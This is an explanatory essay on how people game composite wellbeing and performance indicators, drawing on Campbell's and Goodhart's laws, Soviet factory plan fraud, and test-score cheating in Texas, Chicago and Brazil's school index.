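# The gaming of composite wellbeing indicators and what it shows about targets made of many measures

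## What is a composite wellbeing indicator, and what counts as gaming one?

A composite wellbeing indicator is a single score that combines several measurements to represent how well a group of people is living. The best known is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income for each country. Public bodies build similar scores for schools, hospitals and whole economies, and some of them attach money, jobs or reputations to the results. This gives the people affected a reason to raise the score in the easiest way, which may leave nobody better off.

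Suppose an office worker wears a fitness watch that records her daily steps, hours of sleep and resting heart rate. Each number is an *indicator*, because it stands in for something nobody can measure directly, in this case her health. A screen that shows the three numbers side by side is a *dashboard*. If an app combines them into one wellness score out of 100 by a stated rule, such as an average, that score is a *composite indicator* and the three numbers are its *components*. If her employer then offers cheaper health insurance to everyone who scores 80 or more, the score becomes a *target*, because it carries a reward. If she straps the watch to her dog, she is *gaming* the target, because she raises the score in a way that does nothing for her health.

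Composites are rough instruments even when nobody games them. In *Pointing the way*, El Kotob (2025) compares an index to a passer-by in Abu Dhabi who points a driver towards Dubai. The driver expects a general direction, not one accurate to a fraction of a degree. El Kotob warns against reading such scores as definitive rankings, because the people who build an index have to choose which variables to include, how to put them on a common scale, how to weight them and how to combine them. The comparison suits an index that nobody has a reason to manipulate. When someone stands to gain from the result, even the general direction may be unreliable.

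An organisation can game a target without lying or breaking a rule. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, define gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting performance decline where no target applies. One of their examples is a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that many local health bodies had responded by refusing to book any appointment more than 48 hours ahead. The booked appointments met the target, but patients could not book a visit for the following week.

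### Campbell's law and Campbell's cases

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the classic statement of the problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that when people rely more heavily on a number to make social decisions, it comes under more "corruption pressures" and becomes likelier to "distort and corrupt" the very activity it is supposed to track. Later writers call this Campbell's law, but Campbell wrote of "pessimistic laws". The plural fits because the indicator becomes less accurate and the work it measures also gets worse. He described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

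Campbell opens by comparing Chicago's vote count with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count, while the census had few, and anyone could have evaded those easily. Yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until shortly before he wrote, no political decision had depended on the census.

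Campbell's most detailed example is policing. Some American police departments came under pressure to improve their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Drawing on a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell describes officers who failed to record a complaint, or who waited to record it until they had solved the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, because there was no independent record of complaints. Plea bargaining distorted the rate further, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The measure is weak because the police decide which crimes count as solved. A crime "cleared by arrest", as *The Effect of the Police on Crime* puts it, "is whatever the police say it is". A higher clearance rate also doesn't guarantee less crime. In the economic model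 of *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), weak penalties for wrongful arrest lower the quality of investigations, which weakens deterrence, and some changes in police incentives raise both the clearance rate and crime.

In Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. They taught the children the answers to specific questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, the contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to improve scores on that one test. Most observers found the episode scandalous, but the contractors' defence shows that an accusation of gaming makes sense only if the score stands for something beyond itself. Campbell admitted that the boundary was unclear, noting that people were still arguing over whether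 a teacher might coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

He took the example of the nail factory from the literature on Soviet industry. The factory made its largest nails when planners set the goal by weight and its smallest when they set it by number. Weight and number had both been usable summaries of output before planners made them targets.

In the Vietnam case, the bad indicator began as a reform. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and implausibly large, so the American military replaced them with a stricter figure, the "body count", which included only bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used it to judge battalions, and having bodies to count became a military goal alongside or instead of controlling territory. Campbell even attributed Lieutenant William Calley's part in the My Lai massacre of villagers to this goal. He cited no evidence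 about Calley's motives, and the claim is much weaker than the one about police records.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law began as a narrower observation about central banks and inflation. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in *Improving ratings* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

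Several different failures travel under this name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scorers also means choosing those whom measurement error happened to favour, which is the trouble with drafting basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: at extreme values the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can record.
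- Causal: acting on the system changes the relationship, as when a crowd of new windmills slows the very wind that the builders had measured.
- Adversarial: somebody with other goals exploits the measure, as in the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Gaming falls under the adversarial heading, though a gamer may exploit the other weaknesses too. The regressional kind is worth keeping separate because it can occur without anyone gaming the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. A very high M usually reflects a fairly high G and a good deal of luck, so M overstates G at the top of any ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same equation for different kinds of noise. If the noise is normally distributed (bell-shaped),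 the harm is slight. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that huge errors are more common than huge merits, the relationship reverses among the top scorers, and a higher M goes with a lower G. A hospital or a country can therefore top a table without deserving to, even if it hasn't cheated.

### Five ways to game a score

The crudest way to game an indicator is to falsify the record. The watch-wearer enters eight hours of sleep after sleeping for five, and the police officer leaves a complaint out of the records. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a far larger commercial case. The American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of lasting customer relationships, and pressed its staff hard to raise that number. In response, staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent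 deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent.

Reclassifying cases is safer, since the event stays on record and only its label changes. Campbell reports that the main effect of President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, partly because police forces downgraded offences to less serious categories. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of the figures that the FBI collects from police forces, rejects the view researchers had tended to hold that police files are "non-reactive" data, meaning data that are unaffected by anyone's intention to use them.

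Organisations that serve the public can also select who is counted. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a practice called "creaming". Teaching programmes can do the reverse, and Campbell had heard rumours of some that admitted only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Very low scores are partly due to bad luck, which is seldom repeated, so such a group will do better on the next test even if it learns nothing.

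Moving effort from unmeasured to measured work is probably the hardest of the five to condemn, because the measured work does get done. The watch-wearer gives up swimming, which her watch ignores, and walks instead. James R. Martin's summary of V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on performance measures describes investigators in a law enforcement agency who had a quota of eight cases a month. Near the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent but difficult ones waiting. The summary also describes managers who neglected repairs to pursue monthly production records. Bevan and Hood call these effects "output distortions".

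Finally, people who cannot improve the number may press the measurer to change the method. The watch-wearer and her colleagues might persuade their employer to drop heart rate from the formula. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, warned that "politically motivated changes in record keeping" would follow once governments used records as public indicators, and he mentioned recurrent anecdotes of administrators trying to suppress unwelcome findings. Bevan and Hood cite a claim that some British public spending targets after 1998 were undemanding because of gaming when officials set them. The evidence for this kind of gaming is thinner than for the other four. But a composite gives people more decisions to contest, since its builders must choose the components, scales and weights, and reasonable people can disagree about each.

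### How outsiders detect gaming

Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, the people at the centre cannot tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. The measured work may have improved at the expense of everything else. The figures may be accurate even though the purpose behind the targets was not achieved. Or the organisation may have missed its targets and falsified the data. The score looks the same in each case, so checking it requires other information.

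One approach is to compare the target with an *audit measure*, a measure of the same goal that carries no reward. Official figures for English emergency departments in the early 2000s showed 90% of patients seen in less than four hours. Thomas and Uminsky, citing Bevan and Hood, report that only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. The gap of 21 percentage points gives an inspector good reason to check the records, but it does not prove that hospitals falsified anything. Patients may misremember, or may count their wait from when they arrive, while the hospital counts it from registration.

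Campbell's Chicago figures show a related check, which is to compare a record that is easy to alter with one that is hard to alter. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police, he also reformed their record-keeping, as he had announced he would. Reported thefts of less than $50 rose sharply, while reported killings barely changed. A real crime wave might have raised both, and a murder is much harder to leave out of the records than a petty theft, so the old theft figures had probably been too low. Campbell saw another sign of this in the years before Wilson arrived, when reported petty theft had not risen as expected.

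The other approach looks for bunching at a threshold. If nobody cared about the 80-point line for cheaper insurance, employees' wellness scores would spread smoothly across it. If hundreds of them scored 80 or 81 and almost none scored 78 or 79, the insurer would suspect that the line was shaping the scores. Bevan and Hood describe the same pattern in hospital waiting times, which cluster near the target. Bunching can have an innocent cause, since a hospital that hurries to treat patients who are about to exceed the limit also produces it, and those patients do get treated sooner. But a target also gives units that were beating it a reason to let their performance slip back to the standard. Bunching shows that people responded to the threshold, but finding out how they responded takes further investigation.

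### The claim that many indicators are harder to game than one

A popular remedy for gaming is to use more indicators. Thomas and Uminsky recommend it for AI because training a model largely consists of optimising a metric, which makes every weakness in the metric more dangerous. They advise using "a slate of metrics to get a fuller picture and reduce gaming", and quote Andrew Likierman, who argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2009 that with several metrics "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and contribution to the community. The passage they quote gives no evidence that gaming fell as a result. Thomas and Uminsky also say that users of the slate should "resist the temptation to try to boil these down to a single score",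 so they are recommending a dashboard rather than a composite.

Campbell had proposed something similar, but tentatively. In 1976 he wrote that many commentators, himself included, "assume" that multiple indicators, "all recognized as imperfect", will alleviate the problem, and he immediately added that Ridgway doubted it. He had first made the proposal in *Reforms as Experiments*, which called for "multiple measures of independent imperfection", meaning measures whose errors have different causes. The government would measure a reform's side effects as well as its benefits, the opposition would add its own indicators, and the basic records would stay public under bipartisan audit. He did not ask for a combined score, and he left the relative importance of the indicators to political argument. He also wanted evaluators to judge policies, not individual administrators, because administrators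 who felt threatened would sabotage the measurements. His support for multiple measures is therefore little reason to combine them into one number and use it to reward or dismiss managers.

Ridgway had doubts about both separate measures and composites. With several separate measures, in Martin's summary, a manager must guess whether an improvement in one area is worth a loss in another, and may relieve the pressure on one measure by putting less effort into the others. A composite with explicit weights reduces that temptation. But Ridgway also described a US Air Force composite that brought conflicts over roles and values, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. Of these, only the distorted communication looks much like gaming.

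## Did extra plan targets stop Soviet managers from gaming their quotas?

The Soviet Union judged its factories on many indicators decades before Likierman recommended the practice to businesses. A factory's plan usually included targets for output, product range, costs, wages and labour productivity. Managers gamed these plans anyway, and between 1965 and 1979 the government repeatedly replaced or added indicators to try to stop them.

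### How a plan reached a factory

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), an archival study of accounting fraud, describes how the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities that planners turned into quotas for each ministry and region. Ministries and local authorities then divided the quotas among factories and farms. Industrial quotas were usually in roubles at fixed "plan prices", while quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume.

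A manager's rewards depended on the ratio of reported output to the quota. According to figures that Harrison takes from the economist Joseph Berliner, a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the quota lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. Other members of the management team shared the gains, so they had a reason to help the director meet the quota or appear to meet it.

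### How managers met their quotas

The simplest way to game a target was to make whatever counted for most in the planners' unit of measure. Campbell's nail factory is the usual example, and a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* similarly showed a factory fulfilling its plan with one gigantic nail. The incentive was real, but the cartoon isn't evidence that any factory made such a nail. Similarly, a transport enterprise with a target in tonne-kilometres (weight multiplied by distance) did better by carrying heavy goods a long way.

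The better-documented cases involve quotas set in roubles. *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (Harrison and Kim, 2006) explains how a factory could fill such a quota with less real output, even though the plan price of each existing product was fixed. It could make more of the products whose prices were high for the effort they took. It could also modify a product and ask for a higher price, which planners set largely from the costs the factory itself reported. Suppose a factory had to produce a million roubles' worth of machines at 1,000 roubles each. If it won approval for a slightly altered model at 1,250 roubles, it could meet the quota with 800 machines instead of 1,000. Berliner called such changes "simulated" innovation when they were of no use to the buyer.

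Managers also hid how much they could produce. Planners tended to raise the quota of a factory that had done well, which economists call the ratchet effect, so a director who produced 110% of the plan one year risked a quota he could not meet the next. The safest result was just over 100%. Harrison found 16 fraud cases in which the records gave the claimed figure, and even in these the median claim was 100.9% of the plan, although overfulfilment earned generous rewards.

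Hidden capacity was useful in a bad month. One textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan made its yields look higher by leaving some of its land out of the accounts. *Soviet Planning* (Kushnirsky, 1982), which draws on the author's almost 14 years at a research institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, describes how Gosplan set each year's allowance of materials per unit of output by cutting the previous year's actual use. Enterprises therefore also kept their materials allowances high enough to absorb the next cut.

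Managers rushed to meet their targets as deadlines approached. In the city of Cheliabinsk, builders completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in each of the two previous years. In the last days of the year, local leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plastering, water, drainage or heating, and some had no roof. Repairs to the housing added in 1958 cost 16 million roubles. The city's executive had illegally reduced the 1959 plan, then shared out a million-rouble bonus for fulfilling it.

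### False reporting

When other methods failed, managers reported output that did not exist. The Russian word for this was *pripiski*, meaning goods "added on" to a report. It was a crime, because state plans had the force of law. It was also hard to do alone, since a customer would notice that the goods had not arrived.

Harrison studied summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret government decree against *pripiski* in July 1946. He also studied 101 investigations from 1943 to 1962 by the party's control commission, which dealt with misconduct by party members. The commission found 88 of these cases proven. In cases with a recorded figure, the fraud covered on average 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the investigations. These averages do not describe Soviet managers in general, because officials chose which trials to summarise and which complaints to investigate, and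 probably favoured serious ones.

Harrison classifies the investigated frauds by how managers covered the shortfall and who had to help them. In five cases they used hidden reserves, as the cotton farm did. In 21 cases they counted output from the next period, with the buyer's agreement. Tank factory 255 in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its plan for the month, but it finished the work on 15 September. This left 44% of September's quota outstanding on 30 September. The provincial party secretary told the factory to catch up within five days instead of exposing it. It reported success on 2 October but finished on 15 October. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew the prize was undeserved, began to grumble.

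Another 15 cases were simple frauds, such as a transport depot that invented journeys for its drivers. The most elaborate type, with 23 cases, was a joint scheme between sellers and buyers, nearly always in the countryside. In 1960 farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine received receipts, and payment, for 2,000 tons of potatoes that they were supposed to store until spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought" them back at about twice the price. The farms' records showed a sale, and the state buyer's records showed a purchase and a profitable resale. An inspector who compared the two would have found that they agreed. (The records of 31 further cases were too thin to classify, and some cases fell under more than one heading.)

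The largest scandal began with Nikita Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, party chief of Riazan province, promised very large meat deliveries. Officials tried to keep his promise by slaughtering livestock on a huge scale, counting the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and reporting future deliveries as if they had already happened. Larionov shot himself, and the fraud became public in January 1961.

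Severe punishment was rare. In a campaign between October 1946 and January 1947, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted, typically sent them to prison, and sentenced four to death. Outside such campaigns the party was forgiving. In four out of five of the cases that its investigators considered proven, the offenders were at worst transferred to another post. The penalty had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. The authorities valued experienced managers, and they often could not tell whether a manager had broken the rules for personal gain or to get the job done. Local officials also had an interest in the fraud, because their own reputations depended on the factory's figures.

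The archives are a less certain guide to undetected fraud. Former Soviet officials told researchers that small falsifications were common and large ones rare, yet most of the cases on file are large. Harrison calculates that if small frauds were ten or twenty times as common as large ones, the number of small frauds must have been at least a hundred times the number reported. He supports the ratio of small to large frauds with surveys of scientists, who admit to minor misconduct about 17 times as often as to fabricating data. Soviet managers may have behaved differently, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the scale.

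He also argues that medium-sized conspiracies escaped detection most often, because they had enough members to cover for one another but not so many that somebody was likely to talk. His evidence is that very small and very large groups appear in the files more often than a standard statistical distribution would predict. The shortage of medium-sized groups is much clearer in the trials than in the party investigations, where about two-fifths of cases involved three to five people.

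In the archives, Harrison found three waves of fraud, the largest in 1960, and the average fraud was bigger in years with more cases. This undermines the economist Alec Nove's proposal that Soviet managers cheated about equally from year to year, in which case fraud would exaggerate the level of output but not its growth. Subtracting a fixed percentage therefore could not correct the official figures for a single year.

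### Which targets managers obeyed

Western economists called the numbers used to judge a manager "success indicators", as in the title of Nove (1958), *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. A plan could contain many of them, but some counted more than others. Before 1965 the most important was gross output, the rouble value of everything a factory produced, including unfinished goods. In *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965), a speech to the party's Central Committee, the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, described its main fault, which was that a factory could fulfil its plan with poor goods that nobody bought. Targets for the range of products had not prevented this.

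*Soviet Central Planning* (Hewett, 1984) offers an explanation for why output dominated the other targets. Central planners allocated goods in physical quantities and held the ministries responsible for producing them. The ministries had great influence over the factories. A factory might have a target for quality or for saving energy, but if it delivered too little steel, its ministry was in trouble. Changing the factory's indicators was therefore unlikely to work unless the government also changed how it judged the ministry.

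The 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales, so that goods left in a warehouse would no longer count. It also made profit and profit relative to capital main indicators. Factories had previously received four labour targets, for productivity, number of staff, average wages and total wages. Kosygin kept only total wages, arguing that the others discouraged managers from looking for better ways to raise productivity. The reform thus relied partly on reducing the number of indicators, although factories still had targets for their most important products.

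Soviet writers soon declared the reform a success. Birman (1967), in *Profit Today*, wrote that fears that factories would neglect their product-range targets had proved unfounded. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, another Soviet article, reported that profits at enterprises under the new system were almost 25% higher in 1966 than in 1965. But it also said that some of the data needed to judge the reform's full effect were missing, including how fast the same enterprises' profits had been growing before.

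Kushnirsky gives a much gloomier account of the following years. According to *Liberman Reforms*, a Soviet account of the changes, the switch to sales was supposed to put production "under the economic control of purchasers". But goods were scarce, and purchasers accepted what they were offered because a customer who rejected a bad delivery might not get the next one. Managers turned to products with expensive materials or many bought-in parts, which raised sales without much extra work, so they could exceed their rouble targets while making too few items. Power and gas enterprises pushed customers to take as much energy as possible, especially at the end of the year. The government stopped using sales as a target for those industries in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis.

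### What happened when planners added indicators

By the early 1970s planners had noticed that when one indicator had more influence on bonuses, performance on the others got worse, as economic theories of jobs with several tasks would later predict. They responded by restoring the productivity target in 1973 and adding a target from 1976 for the share of products that earned an official seal of quality. The number of products with centrally planned quantities fell from about 4,000 before the reform to about 2,700 in 1968–70, but was back to about 4,000 by 1981.

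Several indicators now fed into a single bonus. Kushnirsky quotes a general formula from Berliner for the bonus fund in a factory's annual plan:

B = B₀ + W × [a(V − V₀) + b(P − P₀) + c(L − L₀)]

B₀ is the bonus fund set in the five-year plan, and W is the factory's total wage bill in the year before that plan began. V, P and L are the factory's annual targets for output value growth, profit rate and productivity growth. V₀, P₀ and L₀ are the corresponding targets in the five-year plan, and a, b and c are weights. The formula was meant to reward factories for accepting demanding targets. The part in square brackets is a composite indicator, and because it is a sum, a factory could make up for a low productivity target by accepting a higher one for output. The details varied between industries. Managers could also use about 30 special bonus funds to offset penalties elsewhere.

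In 1976–77 planners devised a rule to stop factories from making up for missed deliveries by selling more of something else. Under the rule, planners started from a factory's planned sales, subtracted every shortfall and ignored every surplus. Suppose a factory planned to sell goods worth 100 million roubles, exceeded some contracts by 10 million and fell short on others by 8 million. Its actual sales would be 102 million, but it would get credit for only 92 million. The rule cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979, but according to Kushnirsky it had little effect on deliveries. Plans, delivery terms and prices changed so often that planners struggled to tell which factories were at fault.

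A 1979 decree reduced the role of sales and gave more weight to productivity and quality. Officially these were the two main indicators, but Kushnirsky counted five that affected the bonus. For most industries, the decree also based the productivity figure on net rather than gross output, which removed the reward for using expensive materials. Kushnirsky predicted that factories would now choose products that needed a lot of labour, and that they would still make up for failure on one indicator with success on another. There was little chance to test these predictions because the decree was, in Hewett's words, "virtually stillborn".

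The extra targets did not stop the gaming, though they often changed its form. One reason is that some of them depended on the same figure. Until 1979 labour productivity was gross output divided by the number of employees, so a manager who inflated output also inflated productivity. Campbell had asked for measures whose errors had different causes, but these two shared their largest error. The evidence that the extra targets failed is good but not conclusive, because it comes largely from one well-placed insider and planners kept no comparable group of factories on the old targets.

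### What the targets achieved

Gaming did not make the plans useless. The CIA compared reported plan fulfilment with the physical output of individual products and concluded that Soviet industry could not have met its overall plans. But when the agency's analysts removed hidden price rises from the official statistics, substantial growth remained. Harrison and Kim set the two series side by side for 1951 to 1987:

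| Branch | Official growth, % a year | American estimate, % a year | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Electric power | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

At 8.1% growth a year, electricity output rises about sixteenfold in 36 years. The gap is widest in machinery, where a factory could easily present a slightly changed product as a better and more expensive one. It almost disappears in fuels, because a ton of coal is much the same from one year to the next. How easily managers could redefine the product seems to have mattered more than how many targets they had.

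These figures support the view that planning raised the output of goods the leadership cared about, but they don't separate the effect of the targets from that of the extra resources priority industries received. When the oil industry ran into trouble in the 1970s, for example, the government moved large amounts of equipment and labour into it, and Hewett judged the results satisfactory but expensive. Even some of the frauds involved real production. Factory 255 did build the tanks it had reported, but about two weeks late.

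When a target was impossible, cheating could do less harm than trying to meet it. Riazan could have come closer to its meat target honestly by slaughtering more animals, but that would have left less meat for later years. Harrison concludes that consumers were better off in the long run because officials met part of the plan "with lies rather than meat".

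## Did judging schools on more than one measure stop them from gaming test scores?

Schools are easier to check than Soviet factories were, because researchers can compare the official results with pupils' scores on other tests. In the 1990s many American states and cities began to reward or punish schools for their pupils' scores on a single exam, and some schools gamed it. Brazil, England and Texas have since judged schools on scores that combine several measures. The evidence is clearest in England, where many schools raised their combined score through the component that was easiest to improve, and their scores tended to fall when the government stopped counting that component.

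### The state test and the national test in Texas

Texas introduced its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in 1990 and ran it in full from 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected the evaluations of teachers and principals and sometimes their pay. Results improved so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compared these gains with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests samples of pupils across the country, and its results carry no rewards or penalties for schools, so it can serve as an audit measure. The paper expressed every gain in standard deviations so that tests with different scales could be compared. For a sense of size, third-graders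 in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large classes.

Between 1994 and 1998, the NAEP reading scores of Texas fourth-graders rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Pupils in the rest of the country improved by about as much. Texas pupils' gains on TAAS over the same years ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Only in fourth-grade maths did Texas clearly improve more than the rest of the country on NAEP, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43, and its TAAS gains in that subject were still much larger.

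The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils, which shrank substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap on TAAS was about half the gap on NAEP, where the average white fourth-grader in Texas was a full standard deviation ahead of the average black fourth-grader in reading.

Klein and colleagues were not sure why results on the tests diverged, but they suspected narrow preparation. The state published the questions after each exam, and the next year's version was much like the last, so teachers could drill pupils on the format. Some schools hired outside contractors to help. The researchers also considered whether TAAS was too easy for some pupils, who could not score any higher however much they improved. This could have narrowed the racial gap without any gaming, but it would also have limited the TAAS gains, so it cannot explain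 why they were so large.

*RAND versus RAND*, a critical review in the education policy journal Education Next, objected that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that follows their own state's curriculum. This is a fair point, and it means that the gap between the two tests does not prove misconduct. But it also makes the gains on the state test less impressive, because parents and employers care about how well children read beyond one exam. The review also noted that another RAND team had rated Texas highly on NAEP after using different years and adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, so how well Texas did on NAEP is debatable.

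A smaller study had made Klein and colleagues suspicious. In 1997 about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests, one in maths and two in science. Pupils who did well on TAAS maths tended to do well on the other maths test, with a correlation of 0.46 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Correlations usually rise when researchers compare school averages instead of individual pupils, because some of the chance errors cancel out. The correlations among the three other tests did rise, to between 0.71 and 0.88, but the correlation between TAAS maths and the other maths test fell to 0.02.

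Yet the schools' averages on TAAS maths and TAAS reading had a correlation of 0.85. A school's position in TAAS maths was a good guide to its position in TAAS reading but no guide to its position on a different maths test. If this pattern were general, averaging the two TAAS scores would have done little to correct either, since both seem to have had the same distortion. But the 20 schools came from one part of the state and were not chosen to represent it, so the pattern may not be general. Education Next pointed out that TAAS scores in these schools had lost their usual link with poverty, which was strong across all Texas schools. Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from so few schools.

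### Cheating on several tests at once

Some teachers changed pupils' answers instead of coaching them for the exam, which would at least have taught them something. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in Chicago's public schools, using every pupil's answer to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000. Their sample covered more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once per year.

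Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that staff had cheated. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then barely rose, or fell, the next, since pupils cannot carry forward knowledge they never had. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as half the class giving identical answers to the same run of hard questions, or pupils missing easy questions while getting hard ones right. Either sign can have an innocent cause. The two were almost unrelated in ordinary classes, but sudden jumps in scores were far more common among classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that staff cheated on at least one of the exam's four sections in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes each year, depending on how strange a class's results had to be to count as cheating.

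The true figure was probably higher. When the researchers corrected six answers for half the class on real answer sheets, their method caught fewer than 60% of cases. They also simulated a good teacher who raised scores by the same amount, and the method wrongly flagged that teacher only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check their results by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the normal exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives average gains since spring 2001 in the exam's standard score units. The average class in the city gained 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths on the normal exam.

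| Type of class | Reading, normal exam | Reading, retest | Maths, normal exam | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Classes whose teachers were suspected of cheating lost more than half their reading gain within weeks. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept nearly all of theirs, which is good evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from excellent teaching. The second row seems to show poor teachers who cheated to look average.

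Staff who cheated on one section of the exam were more likely to cheat on the others, so using several scores may be less of a safeguard than it seems. The exam had a reading section and three maths sections. Compared with staff who had cheated on none of the other sections, those who had cheated on one other were ten times as likely to have cheated on a given section. Those who had cheated on two others were almost 30 times as likely, and those who had cheated on all three were 50 times as likely. The sections tested different skills, but the same school staff handled all the answer sheets. They had permission to "clean" the sheets before sending them off, by rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones. Someone willing and able to alter one section could presumably alter the rest with little extra effort.

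Practical obstacles mattered more. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where the teacher had to handle two versions of the exam and two sets of correct answers. Cheating was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils.

Incentives also affected cheating. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed to reach minimum scores. In a class one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy raised the likelihood of cheating on a given section by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65. Those are large increases on a base of 1.1%, especially since the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years. Stronger classes, which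 were unlikely to be penalized under either policy, showed no significant change.

### Choosing which pupils matter

A pass mark gives a school reason to concentrate on pupils just below it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared Chicago pupils who sat exams after the 1996 reform, and after the federal No Child Left Behind law took effect in 2002, with earlier pupils whose previous scores had been similar. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. Concentrating on some pupils need not be dishonest, since the extra teaching was real and those pupils benefited. Jacob and Levitt found that those who cheated in Chicago also favoured certain pupils. They were most likely to help pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, because a few extra marks could lift them over the norm.

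Schools can also change which pupils' scores count. Many of Chicago's special education pupils took the exam, but their scores did not affect the official results. Jacob and Levitt cite work by Figlio and Getzler, and by Cullen and Reback, which found that schools under accountability systems placed more pupils in special education. They also cite Figlio's finding that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing periods. Other researchers found that some schools fed pupils more calories on test days.

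Schools can also remove weak pupils from a tested grade by making them repeat the grade before it. Klein and colleagues reported evidence that Texas schools held back more pupils over time and that more pupils dropped out, both of which would raise average scores without anyone learning more. Brazil designed its national school index partly to discourage schools from holding pupils back.

### Brazil's index of test scores and pass rates

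Brazil created the Basic Education Development Index (Ideb) in 2007. It has become the benchmark for judging mayors, governors and education secretaries, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's students are back where they were in 2019*. Every two years the government multiplies the share of pupils who pass their school year by the average score on Saeb, a standardised test of Portuguese and maths, to give a result from 0 to 10. Pupils take Saeb in the fifth grade, the ninth grade and the last year of high school.

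A simplified example of a school with 100 pupils shows why Ideb multiplies the average test score by the pass rate. Eighty pupils would score an average of 5 on the test, and the other 20 would score 3. If the school passes everyone, the average score is 4.6, the pass rate is 100% and the index is 4.6. If it fails the 20 weak pupils and keeps them out of the test, the average rises to 5, but the pass rate drops to 80% and the index falls to 4.0. A head teacher who wanted a higher Ideb would therefore pass the weak pupils, even though failing them would raise the test average.

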